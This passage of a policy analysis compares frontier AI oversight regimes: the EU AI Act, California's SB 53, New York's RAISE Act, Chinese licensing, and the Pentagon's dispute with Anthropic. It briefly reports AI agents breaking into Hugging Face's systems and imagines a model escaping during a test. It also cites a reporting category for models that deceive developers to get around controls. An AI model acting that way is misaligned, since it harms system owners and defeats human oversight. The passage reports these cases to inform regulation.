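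Even 14 months would be far too long for AI, because a model can be out of date sooner than that. But nobody is proposing trials that follow patients for years, and OpenAI's limited preview in the summer of 2026 lasted only 13 days. A fixed deadline would prevent much of the delay, and Congress could decide whether a model is approved or refused if the agency misses it. An understaffed agency would let some dangerous models through under automatic approval and hold up safe ones under automatic refusal. Refusal is the better default for open weights, which nobody can recall, while automatic approval is easier to defend for a model that its developer can switch off.

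The laws may also take effect late. Under SAFE, the Commerce Secretary's power to halt a model by emergency order would begin almost at once, but most of the other measures would not take effect for 18 months. Hashim and colleagues consider this delay SAFE's biggest problem. The agency needs time to write standards and hire people, but in the meantime, much as in June 2026, the government could block models with very little of the testing meant to inform those decisions.

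### Releases moving abroad

A strict American law could also lead companies to release their models elsewhere, or leave the market to foreign competitors. Moving a frontier laboratory is difficult because it needs thousands of specialists, enormous data centers and chips whose export the American government controls. A company could more easily launch in other countries first, as drug companies did. A licensing law would prevent that only if it covered all releases by American developers, rather than just releases to Americans.

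Foreign developers are a bigger gap. The July version of FRONTIER defined a frontier developer broadly enough to include any entity in interstate or foreign commerce that had trained a model above the threshold, which could cover a Chinese company that sells to Americans. An American regulator could fine the company's American business, or stop domestic firms from using its models, as McKernon and colleagues propose for unregistered ones. But it could not stop Moonshot from posting weights in China or a criminal in a third country from downloading them.

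This limits what any national law can achieve, but it is a weaker argument against having one than opponents suggest. The most capable models still come from a few American companies, and a law that delays a dangerous ability by several months gives defenders time to repair the systems that ability threatens. The argument would become much stronger if foreign open-weight models caught up with the American ones, because the US government would then be holding back something everyone could already get elsewhere.

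### China as encouragement and as warning

Americans who favor regulation have sometimes pointed to China to answer the claim that rules would make the United States lose the AI race. *The Illusion of China's AI Prowess* (2023), by Helen Toner, Jenny Xiao and Jeffrey Ding in *Foreign Affairs*, argued that Chinese language models trailed American ones and that Chinese developers already faced heavy regulation, so American rules would not simply give China the lead. Sheehan, writing for the Carnegie Endowment the same year, thought that policymakers elsewhere could learn from how China builds its AI rules, whatever they thought of the rules' purpose. Neither piece recommended that the United States adopt the Chinese system. Hogue-Spears gives the most praise to the Chinese review itself, as something companies can at least plan around.

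The 2023 argument's claim about Chinese weakness is out of date, since Chinese models are now much closer to the frontier. Their progress strengthens its argument about regulation, because China's developers advanced while more than a thousand services were going through a government review. A review before launch evidently does not have to destroy an industry. It may still have slowed these developers, and nobody knows how far they would have got without it. They could also publish weights without going through the review.

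Opponents cite China both as a competitor and as a warning. In *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), the investor Marc Andreessen argued that the greatest risk of AI was that China would achieve global dominance and the United States would not. He also wrote that China's leaders saw AI as a tool of authoritarian control. The first argument is about speed, and it would count against a slow American regulator even if that regulator cared only about safety. The second is a warning about what a government might do with power over AI, and it leads to free-speech objections that apply to any approval system.

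In Congress, the argument about speed has been more prominent. Ted Cruz, the Republican who chaired the Senate hearing where Altman spoke in May 2025, wanted to beat China by innovating faster and warned against European-style regulation, which in his argument would benefit China. Supporters of the FRONTIER Act share the goal of beating China. Obernolte promised in July that the bill would keep the United States "the global leader in AI".

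Both sides tend to draw stronger conclusions from the Chinese example than it supports. It is fair evidence that companies can operate under a pre-launch review. Showing that such a review catches catastrophic risks would require a case in which Chinese officials found a dangerous capability and stopped the model, and no such case is public.

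## Reporting duties in the European Union, California and New York

Congress has not passed a frontier AI law, but the European Union, California and New York have. The EU's duties for model developers have applied since August 2025 and California's since January 2026, while New York's begin on 1 January 2027. All three require developers to disclose information about their most powerful models, and none requires official consent before a release. However, the European Commission can order a model off the market, and New York forbids large developers to operate without a current filing.

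### Notifying Brussels

The EU's AI Act covers any company that places a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever the company is based, according to the marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Heavier duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which is broader than catastrophic risk because it also includes large-scale harm to fundamental rights or to society as a whole.

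According to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Obligations for GPAI Models Now Applicable*, a model falls into this class if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, which the Act presumes once training has taken more than 10^25 operations. The Commission can also designate a model, on its own initiative or after a warning from a scientific panel. The threshold is a tenth of the 10^26 in the American and Chinese texts, so it covers more models, and officials can use designation to add a dangerous model that took little computing power to train.

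The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks after its model meets the condition or it learns that the model will, as Hannes Snellman's *General-purpose AI models* sets out. Companies book computers for a large training run well in advance, so they will usually know before the run ends that the model will meet the condition. The Commission may therefore learn of a model months before its launch, but it may not learn much, since the notification only has to show that the model meets the condition. The European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* directs companies to an email address at the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

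A developer can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite the computing power used to train it. If the Commission disagrees, the heavier duties apply, but the developer can still release the model. The Commission must publish a list of systemic-risk models and keep it up to date while protecting trade secrets, according to the European Commission's *Article 52*. The Act sets no date for publishing the first list.

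### Safety reports under the code of practice

The EU's AI Act requires developers of systemic-risk models to test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model weights. A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 describes how developers can meet these requirements. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it that year, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Companies that don't sign must show in some other way that they comply with the Act.

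A company that follows the safety chapter sends the AI Office two main documents. The first is its framework, which explains how it decides whether a risk is acceptable and which capabilities call for stronger safeguards. The second is a report on each model, which covers its evaluation results, its safeguards and the company's reasons for thinking it safe enough to release. The chapter singles out four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation of people. An AI Office official should learn far more about catastrophic risk from these documents than a CAC official learns from a content test.

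The timing rules are weaker. The model report is due by the day of release, but a company acting in good faith can send an interim version and deliver the full one up to 15 business days later. The public could therefore have the model for three weeks before the AI Office has the complete evidence, which is too late for open-weight models because released weights cannot be recalled.

The code also sets deadlines for a first report on a serious incident: two days for a major disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for most other serious harm.

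### Recall powers that can work like a veto

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and, if these are insufficient, evaluate the model itself. To do so, it can require access to the model through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code, and bring in independent experts. It can then ask the developer to correct a breach, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

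The Act calls these measures "requests", but a company that refuses one can be fined up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). For a company with €20 billion in annual turnover, the maximum fine is €600 million.

A company still doesn't need the AI Office's approval to launch. If the office has said nothing by launch day, the company can go ahead, whereas a company waiting on the CAC has to keep waiting. The Commission also needs grounds to act, and the company can challenge its decisions in the EU's courts. This arrangement is closer to the American drug law of 1938, under which a product went on sale unless officials intervened.

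In practice, a power to withdraw a model after release can delay the release. If the AI Office told a developer in private that its safeguards looked weak, the developer would have good reason to satisfy the officials first, because a public withdrawal would harm it much more than a few weeks' delay in Europe. The Act provides for a "structured dialogue" before the Commission asks for measures, and lets the Commission make a developer's promises binding. If such talks became routine before launches and companies waited for them to finish, the EU would have de facto licensing. There is no public evidence that this has happened.

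It is also unclear how early the Commission can step in. Stan writes that the Commission can evaluate models before release, but the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Zhang Ying (2026), in *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野*, argues that this exempts unreleased models from the Act's duties on testing, security and incident reporting. But Article 55 requires developers to assess risks that stem from a model's development, and the notification duty can begin before training ends. A reasonable reading is that a company already has duties under the Act while preparing a model for the European market, but probably has none for a model it never intends to release.

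### The separate database of high-risk systems

The AI Act also creates a public database, separate from the list of systemic-risk models, that records AI systems by their intended use. Companies must register systems for "high-risk" uses, such as screening job applicants or deciding who gets credit, before selling them. Many public authorities must also register their use of such systems. Entries on policing, migration and border control go into a section that the public cannot see.

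This database is the closest European equivalent of China's algorithm registry. Both cover a wide range of ordinary products and list who is responsible for them. But registration in the European database depends on the risk to people's safety or rights, not on public opinion, so a frontier model doesn't need an entry just because it is powerful.

The EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, a regulation published in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026). Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the regulation moved the deadlines for high-risk systems to 2027 and 2028 and gave the AI Office a larger role in enforcement. The database will therefore contain little information about the market for some time.

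The amendments also nearly weakened the database. In November 2025, the Commission proposed dropping registration for systems that fall in a high-risk field but that their makers consider harmless enough to be exempt. Negotiators restored the requirement in May 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026*. Without it, a company could have exempted its own product without anyone outside the company knowing. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard's list of key changes (2026) does not mention the 10^25 threshold or the notification of frontier models.

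### California, after the veto of SB 1047

California's first attempt was SB 1047, a 2024 bill by State Senator Scott Wiener. It would not have set up an approval scheme either. An April 2024 draft of the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (California Legislature, 2024) left developers to determine whether their own models were safe. The final text would have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and would have allowed the attorney general to sue. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, objecting that it singled out models by their size and cost rather than by how people used them.

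Newsom then convened a group of experts, and Wiener wrote a new bill based on the group's recommendations, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025. The California Legislature's *SB 53*, a legislative analysis, calls it "much narrower" than the bill he had vetoed.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting any later fine-tuning. Its main duties apply to "large frontier developers", whose revenues, combined with those of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. They must publish a framework explaining how they assess and manage catastrophic risk. The bill defines this as a foreseeable risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.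 With each new model, they must also publish a transparency report summarizing the risk assessments, the results and the role of outside evaluators. They may redact trade secrets and security details if they explain why.

California's Office of Emergency Services receives two kinds of reports, which are kept out of public records. Large developers send it summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models in-house, normally every three months. All frontier developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. If lives are in imminent danger, they must alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The CAC's procedures include nothing similar to the reports on in-house use.

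California has no power to test a model or block its release, but it can seek a penalty of up to $1 million when a large developer breaks its own framework. For example, if a company has promised not to release a model with a certain hacking ability until certain safeguards are in place, the attorney general can enforce that promise in court. But the company can rewrite the framework and has 30 days to publish the new version with its reasons, so it could loosen a rule and release the model before disclosing the change. Every frontier developer must report incidents, but the penalty applies only to large ones.

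### New York's register of developers

New York's RAISE Act was stronger when legislators passed it in June 2025. That version would have banned the release of any model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes and signed the final version on 27 March 2026. Much of the new language comes from California's law, according to the law firm Wiley (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026)).

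The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) sets the same thresholds and requires the same frameworks and transparency reports as California's law, but it is stricter about incidents. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it happened. Repeat violations can cost $3 million. The state's new AI office, part of the Department of Financial Services, can also write further reporting rules without new legislation.

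The main new element in New York's law is registration. *Large frontier developer disclosure* (New York State Senate, 2026) bars large frontier developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless they have a current disclosure statement and have paid their share of the office's costs. The statement gives the company's names, addresses, main owners and contact people. The office publishes a list of the companies that have filed.

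Of the three laws, New York's comes closest on paper to requiring a licence, because it makes operating without the filing illegal. The office could also become more demanding, since it decides what the statement must contain. Chinese officials gained their veto over chatbots by withholding acceptance of a filing, but the New York law gives the office no grounds for rejecting a complete statement. The specific penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is less than 0.1% of the annual revenue of the smallest company covered. The attorney general can seek more, but either sum would be unlikely to stop a company determined to release a model.

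The register also lists companies rather than models. An official could look up who owns a developer and whom to contact, but would have to check the developer's website to see what it had just released.

| | EU, systemic-risk models | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What does it regulate?** | Models placed on the EU market | Frontier developers | Frontier developers whose models are developed, deployed or operating in the state |
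| **What triggers the duty?** | 10^25 operations, or designation | 10^26 operations; most duties also need revenue above $500 million | The same as California |
| **When does it fall due?** | Within two weeks of knowing that the model will qualify | On release, with regular reports on in-house use | The same, plus registration before operating |
| **What does the company hand over?** | A notification, safety reports and, on demand, access to the model | Summaries of risk assessments and incident reports | The same, plus ownership and contact details |
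| **Who tests, and for what?** | The company; the AI Office can test for systemic risk | The company, under its own framework | The company, under its own framework |
| **Can the state refuse?** | Not in advance, but it can order a withdrawal | No | No, if the company files and pays |

### A model due out in 60 days

Suppose an American developer finishes training a model on 1 February 2027 and plans to release it worldwide on 2 April. The model exceeds every threshold. The developer earns billions, has signed the European code, has published its framework, and registered in New York before the January deadline.

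| Date | Recipient | What the developer provides |
|---|---|---|
| 15 February at the very latest, and probably long before | EU AI Office | Notification that the model exceeds 10^25 operations |
| Every three months, on a schedule that may miss the 60 days | California's Office of Emergency Services and New York's AI office | Summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from in-house use |
| By 2 April | The public, on the developer's website | Transparency report for California and New York; summary of the training data for the EU |
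| By 2 April, or by 23 April if an interim report arrives first | EU AI Office | Full safety report on the model |

Nobody has to respond to any of this before the launch. During the 60 days, California and New York might receive nothing about the model. New York already has the company's disclosure statement, and the company doesn't have to file a new one for a new model unless the reported details change.

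To open a public chatbot in China on the same day, the developer would need a suitable Chinese entity, content test results and both CAC filings, and officials would have to be satisfied with the chatbot's answers. That can take several months, so the developer would probably miss 2 April.

Suppose that on 21 February the model breaks out during a test and gets into another company's computers, but nobody is hurt. The European code would call for a first report by 26 February, if the duties apply before release. California and New York would probably get no report, because most of their incident categories require a death, an injury or a full catastrophe. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, but this counts only if it materially raises catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke such deception.

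### What early enforcement has shown

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. California officials decided that the hack did not meet SB 53's threshold for a report, according to Pho (2026) in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. Wiener told Pho that Newsom should have accepted the original bill, SB 1047. His argument has some merit, because SB 1047 would have required a report within 72 hours if a model's unrequested behaviour had clearly increased the risk of critical harm, even if nobody had been hurt. People could still have disagreed about whether this hack clearly increased that risk.

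OpenAI then asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment study of the law's first year (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), likewise concludes that California must make sure officials receive enough information about serious incidents. It defends the law's basic approach of letting companies design their own safety practices and having the government check them. The government's part is still undeveloped, since officials can check little if they see only summaries and hear of an incident only after somebody has been hurt.

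The European authorities moved faster, and the AI Office sent its first formal information requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained the power to enforce the rules, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model developers, found the requests more complex than their title, "Simple request for information", suggests. More than 30 companies received them, and *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (TIC's en la Web, 2026) describes two sets of questions, one about the safety of the most advanced models and the other about copyright and transparency.

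On 11 September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, reminded developers that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). In October Euronews reported that the AI Office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic information requests about their models' break-ins because it considered the documents they had volunteered insufficient. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which relays that report, adds that legal experts dispute whether the Act covers the incidents.

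So far, the Commission has asked questions and issued a warning. It has not publicly fined anyone or ordered a model off the market, and its requests don't show that it could judge a dangerous model quickly. The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), about one for each company that received a letter.

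New York is still setting up its AI office, which made its first full-time hire in September (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026) and opened the registration portal on 10 November (Bot Mutiny, *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters*, 2026). A week later, the attorney general announced a separate unit to enforce the law (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026). The law's incident categories match California's, so New York's 72-hour deadline probably would not have applied to the Hugging Face hack either. The office may be able to use its rule-making power to require more reporting.

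### Where the drafters got their ideas

None of these laws cites Chinese practice as a model. The Commission included the European database in its first proposal for the AI Act in April 2021, almost a year before China's algorithm registry opened. The powers to withdraw and recall come from EU product-safety law, which uses the same words for toys and machinery. If China influenced the Act, it more plausibly served as a warning, since many people read the ban on "social scoring" as a rejection of Chinese practice.

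The findings at the start of SB 53 cite Newsom's expert group and the safety frameworks that leading AI companies had already published voluntarily. New York's findings repeat many of California's almost word for word and mention no foreign law. New York therefore borrowed its reporting duties from California. Illinois has followed with its own frontier AI law, which takes effect in 2027, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026).

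## Approval powers used for political ends, and legal limits on them

Officials who can withhold a release can use that power to demand things from a company that have nothing to do with safety. The CAC publishes no refusals, so outsiders can't tell whether it does this with chatbots. But another Chinese regulator has licensed video games for years, and the whole industry could see when it stopped issuing licenses.

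### Two freezes in Chinese game licensing

A company needs a state licence number before it can sell a video game in China. In March 2018, a government reorganization put game licensing under the Communist Party's propaganda department, and new licences stopped. Officials never formally announced the halt or said when it would end. In August, eight government bodies published a plan to reduce short-sightedness in children, which called for limits on the number of new online games. That month, Tencent had to stop selling *Monster Hunter: World* days after its launch, although the game already had a licence. Approvals resumed in December.

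The games regulator froze approvals a second time, publishing none between 22 July 2021 and 11 April 2022. Early in the freeze, a newspaper owned by the state news agency Xinhua called games "spiritual opium", and the regulator limited under-18s to one hour of online play a day, only on Fridays, weekends and public holidays. Tencent and NetEase, the two largest games companies, waited until September 2022 for their next licences. Annual approvals fell from more than 9,000 in 2017 to about 500 in 2022.

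Protecting children is a legitimate aim, and the reorganization explains part of the first delay. But a puzzle game for adults had to wait as long as a violent shooter for teenagers. The freezes also gave officials leverage over games already on sale. During the first freeze, Tencent began checking players of its biggest game against police identity records.

After South Korea agreed to host an American missile-defence system, China licensed no South Korean games from March 2017 until December 2020. Beijing never acknowledged a ban, but the timing suggests that officials used game licensing to punish the South Korean government.

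China's Administrative Licensing Law generally gives officials 20 working days to decide on a licence, with a possible extension of 10, and lets applicants challenge a decision. Yet each general freeze lasted about nine months and ended when officials chose to end it. The legal deadline does little to prevent such delays if no court will enforce it. The CAC calls its chatbot review a filing, which presumably exempts it from even these limits. No freeze in chatbot filings is known to have occurred, but the rules would not prevent one.

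### A neutrality test for federal purchases

The American government has leverage over AI companies partly because it is a large customer. On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which relies on his authority over federal agencies and their purchasing. It allows agencies to buy only large language models that follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" means a model should be accurate and acknowledge uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" means developers should not deliberately build partisan or ideological judgments into its answers, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

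To justify the order, the administration cited an image generator that had changed the race or sex of popes and America's founders. A government agency has good reason to want accurate tools. Critics said the order is itself partisan because the only ideology it singles out is "diversity, equity and inclusion", which it defines to include concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism.

The order can't stop a release, and it says the government should be hesitant to regulate models in the private market. It also lets companies comply largely by disclosing information such as a model's standing instructions and test results. It could still affect other customers, because developers often sell the same model to everyone. Neutrality would be a much more dangerous criterion in an approval law, because an official could find bias in almost any model by choosing the right questions, and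 then hold the model back until its answers changed.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. In autumn 2025 the Department of War, as the administration now calls the Defense Department, asked the company to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

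According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), on 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the department's terms. If it did not, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. He was threatening to treat the same company as both a danger to national security and essential.

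Anthropic refused publicly on 26 February. The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. On 3 March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws.

The department said Anthropic might alter or disable Claude during a military operation. It also cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in an operation abroad. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), press reports identified that operation as the January capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and Anthropic suggested the exchange reflected a misunderstanding. Anthropic said Claude wasn't reliable enough for the two uses it prohibited, and that it couldn't change or shut down a model already on the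 department's systems. It argued that officials were punishing it for criticizing them in public.

Each law sends challenges to a different court, so Anthropic sued twice on 9 March. The courts reached opposite conclusions.

| | District court in California | Appeals court in Washington (D.C. Circuit) |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
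| Who can pose the risk | An "adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" who may manipulate a product so as to deny its function |
| Does Anthropic qualify? | No | Yes, whatever its motives |
| Free speech | Officials retaliated for public criticism | Officials acted because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Fair procedure | Anthropic should have had a hearing first | A chance to respond afterwards was enough |
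| Early ruling | Suspended the government's measures on 26 March | Refused to suspend the designation on 8 April |
| Decision | For Anthropic, 27 August | For the department, 2–1, 25 September |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found very little evidence for the designation. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, and its remaining argument was that it couldn't trust the company. On 4 March, the day after the designation, a senior official had written to Anthropic that the two sides were "very close". Lin left the department free to choose another supplier, but ruled that Hegseth had no authority to stop contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic.

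The majority in Washington gave more weight to the department's dependence on its supplier. Anthropic trains its restrictions into each new version of Claude, and the military can't use an old version forever. The court observed that such restrictions had more than once stopped government users from completing tasks (Stanciuc, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, 2026). This is a real concern for a military customer. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the 2018 law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (quoted in ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026).

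CCIA, a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in court, warns in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling could turn a defence against foreign espionage into a way to coerce suppliers. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) predicted that the court would probably grant it.

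The department was entitled to stop buying Claude, but Hegseth threatened the designation during a contract negotiation, six days before an official wrote the memo assessing the risk. Even if the Washington court is right about the law, this timing suggests he wanted the designation at least partly as a bargaining tool.

Neither law allowed officials to stop Claude's public release. With a release veto, they could have held back Anthropic's next model until the company accepted the contract. The Commerce Department's June export letter did take two Anthropic models off the market. Nothing in the public record ties that letter to the Pentagon dispute, but the letter included no specific reasons, so outsiders couldn't rule out a connection.

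### Is approval before release a prior restraint?

A prior restraint is a government order or licensing rule that stops speech before publication, instead of punishing it afterwards. American courts presume that prior restraints violate the First Amendment. If publishing a model counts as speech, a law requiring approval before release would be hard to defend.

Opponents of approval can argue that a chatbot produces text, that its developer makes editorial choices about what it will say, and that the public has a right to read the result. They can also cite *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), an export-control case in which a federal appeals panel ruled that requiring a mathematician to get a licence before publishing encryption source code was an unlawful prior restraint. The court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed the rules before a final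 ruling. The argument is strongest for open-weight models, because posting weights looks most like publishing code. This is a problem for regulators, who cannot stop those models after release.

Supporters of approval reply that a model is a product, or that its actions are conduct rather than speech. They argue that people don't read a model's weights to learn the developer's opinions, and that a model that breaks into a computer is doing more than expressing a view. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), an appeals court accepted that a program for decrypting DVDs was speech but allowed restrictions on it because of what it could do. In May 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's death, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat Character.AI's chatbot output as speech and let product-liability claims go ahead.

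The courts haven't settled the question, and the answer may depend on what officials test. Officials could fairly easily defend testing whether a model can break into a network, since that regulates a dangerous function, but they would have a harder time defending a test of its political opinions. The Supreme Court ruled in 2011 that video games are protected speech, so Chinese-style game licensing would almost certainly be unconstitutional in the United States. Tests for harmful persuasion are a harder case than hacking tests, because persuasion is mostly speech.

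### The *Freedman* safeguards

In 1962 Ronald Freedman, who ran a cinema in Baltimore, showed a film without first submitting it to Maryland's board of censors. The state agreed that the board would have approved the film, but convicted Freedman anyway. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965). It still allowed states to review films in advance, but required censors to act by a short deadline and bear the burden of proof, and required a prompt court decision. Maryland rewrote its law to comply, and its board continued reviewing films until 1981.

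Under *Freedman*, the censor must approve the film or go to court within a brief period fixed by law. China's filing process for large models has no such deadline, and published accounts of the MONITOR Act, Senator Schiff's licensing bill, do not mention one.

Maryland made the exhibitor prove that a film deserved protection, but the Court put the burden of proof on the censor. In China, the company must satisfy the CAC, which never has to prove that a chatbot is unsafe. MONITOR, like other licensing schemes, appears to put the burden on the developer. Congress could divide the burden by requiring developers to run the tests and hand over the results, and requiring the government to show a court that those results reveal a serious danger.

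**Prompt judicial review.** Article 17 of China's 2023 Measures provides no appeal. General Chinese law allows some lawsuits against agencies that fail to act, but a company would have to sue a regulator whose goodwill it needs, in courts that answer to the Communist Party. American developers would be better off even if MONITOR had no appeal provision, because the Administrative Procedure Act generally lets companies challenge an agency's final decisions and unreasonable delays.

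However, American courts can be slow. Anthropic waited 171 days for a decision in California and 200 days in Washington, even though the Washington court had agreed to speed up the case. A frontier model could be out of date by then. Both early rulings came within 30 days, but only one helped the company.

Some AI laws may be constitutional without all of these safeguards. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the Supreme Court ruled that a permit system for park events didn't need all of them because permits didn't depend on what people planned to say, though the system still needed clear standards that a court could apply. A law limited to hacking and weapons tests might be treated the same way, but the safeguards would still be useful protection against abuse.

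### Do drug regulators abuse the same power?

Supporters of licensing can point out that American regulators have approved drugs and aircraft for decades without routinely punishing a president's opponents. The FDA and the FAA base their decisions on technical evidence, and companies can challenge those decisions in court. The FAA's worst recent failure, its certification of the Boeing 737 MAX, came from trusting the manufacturer too much.

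Drug regulation has had political interference, though. In 2003 an FDA advisory committee voted 23 to 4 to make Plan B, an emergency contraceptive, available without a prescription, but the agency's leaders rejected the application the next year. In 2011, under a president from the other party, the FDA was ready to remove the remaining age limit, but the health secretary overruled it. A federal judge found political motives behind decisions in both administrations and corrected the abuse by ordering wider access, but not until 2013, ten years after the original application.

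The FDA resisted pressure better in 2020, when Trump wanted a COVID-19 vaccine before the November election. The agency published its expectation that companies would follow trial participants for a median of two months after vaccination, so officials could not later lower the number unnoticed. Trump called the standard a "political hit job", but the FDA kept it and issued the first authorization in December.

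Broadcasting is a less comforting comparison, and in some ways a closer one, because its regulator oversees companies that produce speech. In 1972 President Nixon privately said that the *Washington Post* would have trouble renewing its television licences, and some of his associates later took part in challenges to them. In July 2025 the Federal Communications Commission approved the sale of Paramount, which owns CBS, after the buyer promised to appoint an ombudsman to review complaints of bias and to have no diversity programmes, neither of which had much to do with whether it could safely hold a broadcasting licence.

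An AI regulator would have some of the FDA's protections against political abuse, because testing a model's hacking ability produces technical evidence. But the FDA reviews products from hundreds of companies, so unusual treatment of one stands out. There are only about five frontier AI laboratories, and each sells to the government and sometimes criticizes it, so a biased decision would be harder to recognize. The FDA's mostly good record suggests that abuse can be limited, but an AI regulator would probably face more temptation.

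### Design features that limit abuse

The most useful protection is probably a closed list of dangers. An approval law could list serious cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and loss of control, and forbid refusal on any other ground. The Anthropic cases show how much definitions matter. The law with the narrower definition did not cover an American company that stated its contract terms openly, while the law with the broader definition did, and the Washington court said it had "no quarrel" with the California ruling on the narrower law. A catch-all such as "national security", or one like the catch-all for illegal content among China's 31 risks, would undo the protection of a closed list.

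Published criteria help when they are specific enough for outsiders to check, as the FDA's two-month standard was. "Ideological neutrality" is too vague for that. Publishing a bad criterion also doesn't make it acceptable, as China's published list of political risks shows. The government can keep individual hacking tasks secret and still publish the kinds of ability it tests, the level at which it refuses approval and the safeguards that would change that decision.

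A review deadline works only if missing it has a consequence. If the consequence is automatic approval, an understaffed agency could let models through without adequate review, but if it is automatic refusal, officials can block a model by waiting. The rule from *Freedman* avoids both problems by requiring the agency to approve the model or ask a judge for more time. For open weights, the judge could keep the release on hold during a short hearing.

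The July version of the FRONTIER Act came closer to this than the published descriptions of MONITOR do. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Frontier Act Section by Section* (2026), a developer facing an emergency order could seek a fast administrative hearing, where the Commerce Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. Congress would receive a copy of every order. The bill would also have made this procedure the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk.

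That last rule is valuable because officials who can't meet the conditions of one law may turn to another. But it covers only one justification. An official could still call the problem an export or supply-chain risk, so Congress would also need to stop agencies from using the powers meant for those risks as substitutes for a release ban.

Independent testing helps less than it seems to if officials can ignore the results. The Plan B committee could not prevent a political decision, but its lopsided vote became useful evidence in court. When officials overrule the testers, they should have to publish their reasons, removing only dangerous technical details.

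The events of June 2026 showed that calling a scheme voluntary or disclaiming licensing in a single order offers almost no protection. An appeal to the same official who made the decision is also a weak safeguard. Hegseth offered Anthropic such an appeal and denied it on 3 June, three months after the designation.
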